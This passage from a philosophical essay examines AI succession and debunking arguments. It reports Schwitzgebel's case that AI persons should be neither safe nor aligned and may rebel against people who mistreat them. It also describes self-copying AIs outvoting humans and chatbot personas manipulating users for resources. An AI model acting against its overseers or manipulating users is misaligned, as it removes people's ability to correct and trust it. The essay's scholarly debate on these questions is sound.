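Schwitzgebel also compares conscious AIs to children, but on grounds of responsibility rather than kinship. MIT Technology Review quotes him as saying that if we create conscious robots, we are substantially responsible for their welfare, and "that is the root of our special obligation". He and Garza argue that we would owe such AIs more than we owe human strangers, because we would have caused them to exist and chosen many of their features, perhaps including how happy they usually are.

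Schwitzgebel and Garza test this on an owner who spent $1,000 building a robot with a fully human mind and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him with Ana and Vijay, who have a son, give him eight happy years, and painlessly kill him when he turns nine because they want to buy a boat. The boy would never have existed if his parents had expected to support him until he was eighteen, but that does not excuse them. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) extend the point to artificial life in general and deny that owing their existence to us makes such beings matter less.

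Responsibility is a better basis for the analogy than descent, because a maker of AIs and a parent really could share it. Those who build, buy or adopt an AI bear the most responsibility, though Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a whole society shares the blame if it knowingly accepts policies that harm its AIs.

However, a duty to care for someone doesn't include a duty to give way to them. The violinist had to feed her son and give him a fair start, but she never had to give him her chair in the orchestra. He would have had no grounds for complaint if she had kept it until she was seventy.

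Schwitzgebel later goes beyond care, arguing in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) that AIs with the moral standing of human beings should be neither safe nor aligned. He calls an AI safe if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match ours. He argues that anyone with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first and will rebel if others treat them badly enough. In his view, designing a race of people who are delighted to serve us would mean designing slaves. Wise parents, he says, hope that their children will learn to think independently, and even to act against their parents' interests if that is best overall.

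This does involve giving up some power, since we could no longer be sure that our creations could not turn on us. But Schwitzgebel asks for equality, and his AI person insists only on its turn with the library books. Hanson's successors come to run the world, so they need a different justification.

Equality could still lead to displacement if AI persons can copy themselves. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits into a million persons, each of whom claims an unemployment benefit and votes, and who merge within days into a single being that keeps all the benefits. If every person has one vote, humans could lose control of their governments without anyone deciding that the abler should rule. Schwitzgebel and Garza raise this as a problem for equal rights and do not suggest that we should simply accept the result.

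Schwitzgebel also allows exceptions. He thinks we could reasonably create a safe and aligned superintelligent person if all of humanity were at risk and only such a person could save it. We could also satisfy his principle by not making AI persons at all. He advises against building AIs whose moral status is unclear, but he does not object to safe and aligned AI that we know lacks humanlike moral standing. A couple who decide not to have a child likewise wrong no child, even though parents owe a great deal to the children they have.

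## Whether resistance to AI successors can be debunked too

A violinist may be delighted that her son has surpassed her and still dread being surpassed by a machine. A debunker who traces her delight to natural selection should also ask whether selection explains her dread. If selection biased parents in favour of their children, it may also have biased people against anything as strange and powerful as an advanced AI. Her dread would then be no better than her delight as evidence of whether being surpassed is good or bad.

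### Hanson on fear of the strange

Robin Hanson, who regards AIs as our descendants, developed this idea after recording about a dozen conversations on AI risk in 2023. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he proposes that people's opinions depend mostly on how partial they feel to "our" end of a line that runs from humans to AIs. Those who felt most partial also tended to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at uniting against us, and to think that AIs' experiences would matter less. Hanson argues that it would be hard to explain why these views go together unless partiality caused them.

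In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson explains this resistance by what he calls fertile factions, groups of similar creatures in which selection favours members who favour one another. Our ancestors often belonged to such groups, so they evolved a rule of thumb to be warier of creatures that differ more from themselves. Children and grandchildren are exceptions, loved even when they turn out very different. But few of our ancestors could do much for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, and until recently nobody could favour descendants without DNA, so selection gave us no general fondness for distant descendants. To many people an AI feels about as different as a mind could be, and Hanson thinks the rule is misfiring. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he compares the result to the "othering" of human groups, which most people now say they disapprove of.

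People may side with humans because the arguments have convinced them that AIs will be powerful and deceptive, which would be a simpler explanation for why the views Hanson describes go together. He admits that causation can run both ways, and a dozen conversations with people he invited can't show which direction is more common.

The timing of the alarm also fits more than one explanation. Hanson worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, and he later wrote in Quillette that people used to talk about AI quite differently. He guessed that recent advances had made human-level AI seem real and so triggered "primal instinctive fears". But rapid advances would also worry someone without such instincts. Hanson saw little concrete reason for worry in 2023, partly because he thought AIs were at least decades from being able to do most human jobs. *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) reports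 that by November 2026 many circles in San Francisco were discussing self-improving AI as perhaps only months away. When people have more concrete reasons for alarm, there is less need to explain it by instinct.

Fear is also harder to debunk than moral belief. People who failed to notice predators or hostile neighbours often died young, so selection should have given us fears that track danger at least roughly. One reader answered Hanson that humans evolved instincts against predators, parasites and enemy tribes, and would be right to treat AIs as enemies if AIs behaved like any of these. But such instincts give many false alarms, because an animal that flees a harmless rustle loses only a few seconds, while ignoring a leopard may get it killed. The violinist's dread is therefore some evidence that AI is dangerous, though probably not much, and it isn't evidence that being surpassed by a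 harmless AI would be bad.

### Jaquet on favouring humans

People who resist AI successors may also hold the moral belief that humans matter more than other beings. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report about Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human.

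Philosophers call people speciesists if they give a human's interests more weight than an animal's equal interests. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, François Jaquet (2022) offers a debunking argument against the belief that humans matter more. He claims that this belief comes largely from tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group. On his account, people notice which groups matter around them, sort others into members and outsiders, and come to believe that they owe outsiders less.

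Even an arbitrary division into groups can set this off. In an experiment that Jaquet describes, researchers openly split people into two groups at random, and the participants still favoured their own group when handing out money. They cared more about keeping ahead of the other group than about getting the most for their own. Jaquet also cites studies in which participants matched names with words, as evidence that people think of animals as outsiders. British participants connected animal words such as "wild" with French names more often than with English ones.

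Jaquet gives two reasons for distrusting beliefs that come from tribalism. The first is that tribalism evolved, so it would lead to moral truths only by accident. The second is that tribalism helps to produce racist beliefs, which we already know to be false. The second reason doesn't depend on any view about evolution and moral truth, and it is the kind of independent evidence of error that Vavova thinks a debunker must produce.

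The evolutionary claim is less secure. According to The Vegan Society's *Is speciesism inevitable?*, studies by Matti Wilks and her colleagues found that children as young as five tend to be much less speciesist than adults. This suggests people learn to favour humans. But the studies did not cover infants, and people with an evolved tendency to favour their own group might still have to learn which groups count.

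In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider an argument about machines similar to Jaquet's about animals. They imagine that people are biased against digital minds because of the opportunities for cooperation that our ancestors had. If so, they argue, this origin might well debunk the practice of ignoring digital minds' preferences when deciding which values AI systems should follow.

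Even if that is right, it doesn't show that we should welcome AI successors. Jaquet's opponents give some interests less weight than equal human ones, but it is unclear whether machines have interests at all. If they do, we should perhaps give them equal weight, but people who give animals equal weight do not conclude that chimpanzees should replace humanity. Jaquet also mentions intelligent, peaceful aliens. It would surely be wrong to treat them as we treat farm animals, but that doesn't mean we should give them the planet.

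### Objections that do not depend on alarm

Even if Hanson and Jaquet are right about where the alarm and the favouritism come from, opponents of AI succession also give reasons for their view. One can test whether a reason depends on the alarm by imagining a more familiar successor and asking whether the reason still seems convincing.

If a human army planned to kill everyone in a city and settle its own families there, the residents would object as strongly as if machines planned it. They would still object if the soldiers were their cousins. So the objection to losing human lives doesn't rest on wariness of strangers or on favouring humans over other species.

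Partiality could still distort people's estimates of how likely AIs are to kill. Hanson points out that our human descendants might also take property, and perhaps lives, from older generations, and he asks why we should worry more about AIs. That is a fair question, and people who dislike AIs may answer it too quickly. But it is about how likely the killing is, and it doesn't justify a succession in which people do die.

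The objection about consent passes the same test. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that successionists would mostly have to use force or trickery, and that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later. People object to foreign rule on similar grounds even when the rulers look and talk much as they do. One reader replied that AI succession could preserve humanity. If so, the objection about lives would no longer hold, but people could still complain that nobody had asked them. Tribalism may explain why we seldom think of asking AIs for their consent, but asking them would not make it acceptable to ignore humans.

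Doubts about machine consciousness are more open to debunking. Jaquet reports that people tend to deny that outsiders have sophisticated emotions, and Hanson says that many who favour humans worry that AIs would have no feelings. Some of the doubt may therefore be prejudice. But our feelings can also mislead us in the other direction, since people warm to robots that have big dark eyes but presumably feel nothing.

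In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace disliked the idea of a future filled with processes that have no experience and only try to make a number go up. Hanson replied that customers would want AIs that at least seemed to have experiences, and that the easiest way to achieve this might be to give them real ones. Grace was not sure anyone could add conscious joy so easily, and she suspected people might prefer assistants without it.

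Hanson's reply is a guess about engineering and customers, and it doesn't suggest that Grace's concern comes from prejudice. She would presumably object just as much to replacing people with human bodies that felt nothing. A commenter on Hanson's post thought that Hanson was imagining AIs with beliefs and values, while his opponents were imagining something closer to automated factories that go on building self-driving cars after the people have gone. People could settle that disagreement by finding out what AIs are like, but not by explaining why anyone fears them.

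A debunker could still reject our belief that killing is bad on the grounds that selection produced it, but would then face Kahane's dilemma. The same argument would equally discredit the belief that it is good for a life to go well, and without that belief it is hard to see why we should welcome an AI successor.

### Kulveit's explanation of successionism

Debunkers can also ask why anyone wants AI successors. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), ideas in favour of AI succession have gradually gained momentum. To explain their appeal, Kulveit starts with how ideas spread in general.

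He says some ideas spread because they are useful or true, and others because they relieve tension. He relies on a theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce the errors in them. When a person's beliefs lead to contradictory predictions, the conflict is uncomfortable, so an idea that removes it has an advantage whether or not it is true.

Kulveit thinks people who build AI feel strain because they also want to think of themselves as good. He adds other sources of tension, including sadness at becoming obsolete, the wish to be on the winning side, and long experience of technology improving life. To relieve these tensions, an idea should present the builders as heroes and the future as good. "AIs as our children" does this rather well. If AIs are our children, their success is no defeat for us, and their builders are something like parents.

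Teslo's essay opens with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He expects an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer a different outcome, but he sees no alternative and thinks this one is much better than everyone dying. He has found a way to live with the tension Kulveit describes, but his attitude sounds more like resignation than a parent's pride.

Kulveit thinks that AI systems may also help spread successionist ideas. Some chatbot personas claim to be conscious, form bonds with users and arouse their protective instincts. The personas that get people to give them resources are more likely to persist, and they often promote stories of partnership between humans and AI. People could develop parental feelings towards an AI in this way whether or not it had any feelings.

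This is plausible, but Kulveit does not measure any of it. He says the tension is strongest among people close to AI development, so we would expect successionism to be most common there. Even if a survey confirmed this, the reason might be that people who already like the idea of AI successors go to work in AI. One reader who thought powerful AI could prevent the extinction of all intelligence noted that they did not work in the field. Another suspected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume progress is good.

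Moravec is also a difficult case because he published *Mind Children* in 1988, when AI researchers had much less reason to feel guilty about endangering the world. Relief of tension may help explain why people repeat his phrase now, but it probably doesn't explain why he came up with it. Kulveit could accept this, since he expects new ideologies to recombine old ideas.

The same mechanism can explain a belief that favours humans. In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet had earlier applied it to people who eat meat even though they think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. He argued that they ease their discomfort by deciding that animals' interests matter much less than ours.

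### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, commented that it was bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. He wanted three separate posts: a neutral one about how large systems of ideas spread, one arguing against successionism, and one explaining why successionism spreads. He thought that by combining them, Kulveit had given the AI safety side a new weapon against its opponents.

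Ngo thought the same analysis would apply to AI safety, and other readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggested how. One mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's idea that worrying about AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret and important knowledge. Another wondered whether it might be comfortable to think disaster very likely, because further bad news would hardly hurt and people who failed to prevent the disaster would have less reason to blame themselves.

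Kulveit did list some counter-arguments to his opponents in an appendix. He told Ngo that readers tend to get lost without a case study, but conceded that he could have used several. He told another critic that he thought successionism suited this treatment because questions about value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and they tend to pick reasons that fit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he discusses, and that those who examine the arguments see clear mistakes.

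If he is right about the mistakes, something other than good arguments probably persuades successionists. But he can't use this as a reason until he has shown that the arguments are bad, which Ngo wanted him to do first.

Some of the arguments do not depend on thinking of AIs as children. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down people's views on AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes four speakers who argue that AI could carry life from Earth into space, where humans are too fragile to survive for long. The reader who did not work in AI argued that humans may well destroy themselves with or without AI, and that building powerful AI makes it more likely that some form of intelligence survives. One could answer that AI may be the greatest danger, or that a machine's survival would do little for the people who died, but pointing out that the argument is soothing would not answer it.

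### Two intuitions in numbers

Suppose a woman thinks, leaving her intuitions aside, that there is a 40% chance that humanity should welcome AI successors. She has an intuition in favour, which comes from how parents feel about their children, and she takes it to be four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. She also has an intuition against, which she takes to be six times likelier if the claim is false, so its ratio is 1/6. The method is the same as for a single intuition, except that she now multiplies by both ratios:

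new odds = (0.4 / 0.6) × 4 × 1/6 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Debunking an intuition completely changes its ratio to 1.

| Intuitions she keeps | Odds that humanity should welcome AI successors | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Only the one against | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Only the one in favour | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Neither | 2 to 3 | 40% |

A debunker who discredits only one intuition can therefore move her to 10% or 73% without giving her any new argument for or against AI successors. Debunking both leaves her only slightly more favourable than she was.

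Partial debunking can leave her confidence unchanged. Jaquet cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols's view that a belief is unjustified only to the extent that it depends on a defective process. If debunking halves the force of both intuitions, their ratios become 2 and 1/3, and her confidence stays at 31%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two intuitions are independent, both in a world where the claim is true and in a world where it is false. In each world, people who have one intuition must be no more or less likely than people who lack it to have the second. This may not hold, because someone devoted to her family might be quick both to welcome a child's success and to fear a threat to her children.

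For example, suppose that 80% of people would have the intuition in favour if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, and that 10% would have the intuition against if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. The ratios are still 4 and 1/6. But if everyone with the rarer intuition in each case also has the more common one, then 10% of people would have both if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. The combined ratio is then 1/2, so her confidence should be 25%, not 31%.

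The figures are also right only if both intuitions concern the same claim. If she likes the thought of AIs surpassing us but dreads their replacing us, her intuitions don't conflict, and she can keep both. A ratio of 4 is also generous to the parental analogy, since most people don't relate to AIs as parents do to their children. If the right ratio is close to 1, debunking the parental intuition will hardly change her view of AI.

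### Reasons for debunking only one side

Jaquet quotes a rule from Kahane for using debunking arguments in a dispute. Before citing a distorting influence on an opponent's belief, you should at least rule out that the same or a similar influence shaped your own. A successionist who dismisses the violinist's dread as an evolved bias but trusts her delight breaks this rule, unless he can point to a relevant difference between the two feelings. The same goes for an opponent of succession who trusts the dread and dismisses the delight. An evolutionary origin can't be the difference, because natural selection may well have produced both feelings.

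Parental love often leads people to favour their own children unfairly, but tribalism has helped to produce racism, so its record of error looks worse. That gives successionists some reason to distrust the belief that humans matter more, but much less reason to distrust fear, which often warns us of real dangers. Jaquet thinks that beliefs about special duties to relatives come from kin altruism rather than tribalism, but says that they might be unjustified too, because kin altruism also evolved. Dale and Saad are more protective of these beliefs, and warn that an AI trained to accept Jaquet's argument might go on to discard "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family".

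A feeling may also be more reliable in circumstances like those in which it evolved. This could justify trusting a mother's love for her son more than a stranger's warmth towards a robot. But the principle does not favour either side in the dispute about AI, because neither parental love nor fear of rivals evolved in a world with intelligent machines.

Opponents of succession have a better reason to treat the two sides differently if their case depends less on intuition. If someone welcomes AI successors only because parents welcome being surpassed, she has little support for her view once a debunker discredits that feeling. But an opponent who objects to killing people, or to deciding their future without asking them, can give up her dread of machines and keep the objection. In the calculation, such objections belong in the starting figure, along with arguments in favour, such as the survival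 of intelligence. If the objections lead her to start at 10% instead of 40%, her confidence would rise only to 31% even if a debunker discredited her dread but not her parental intuition.
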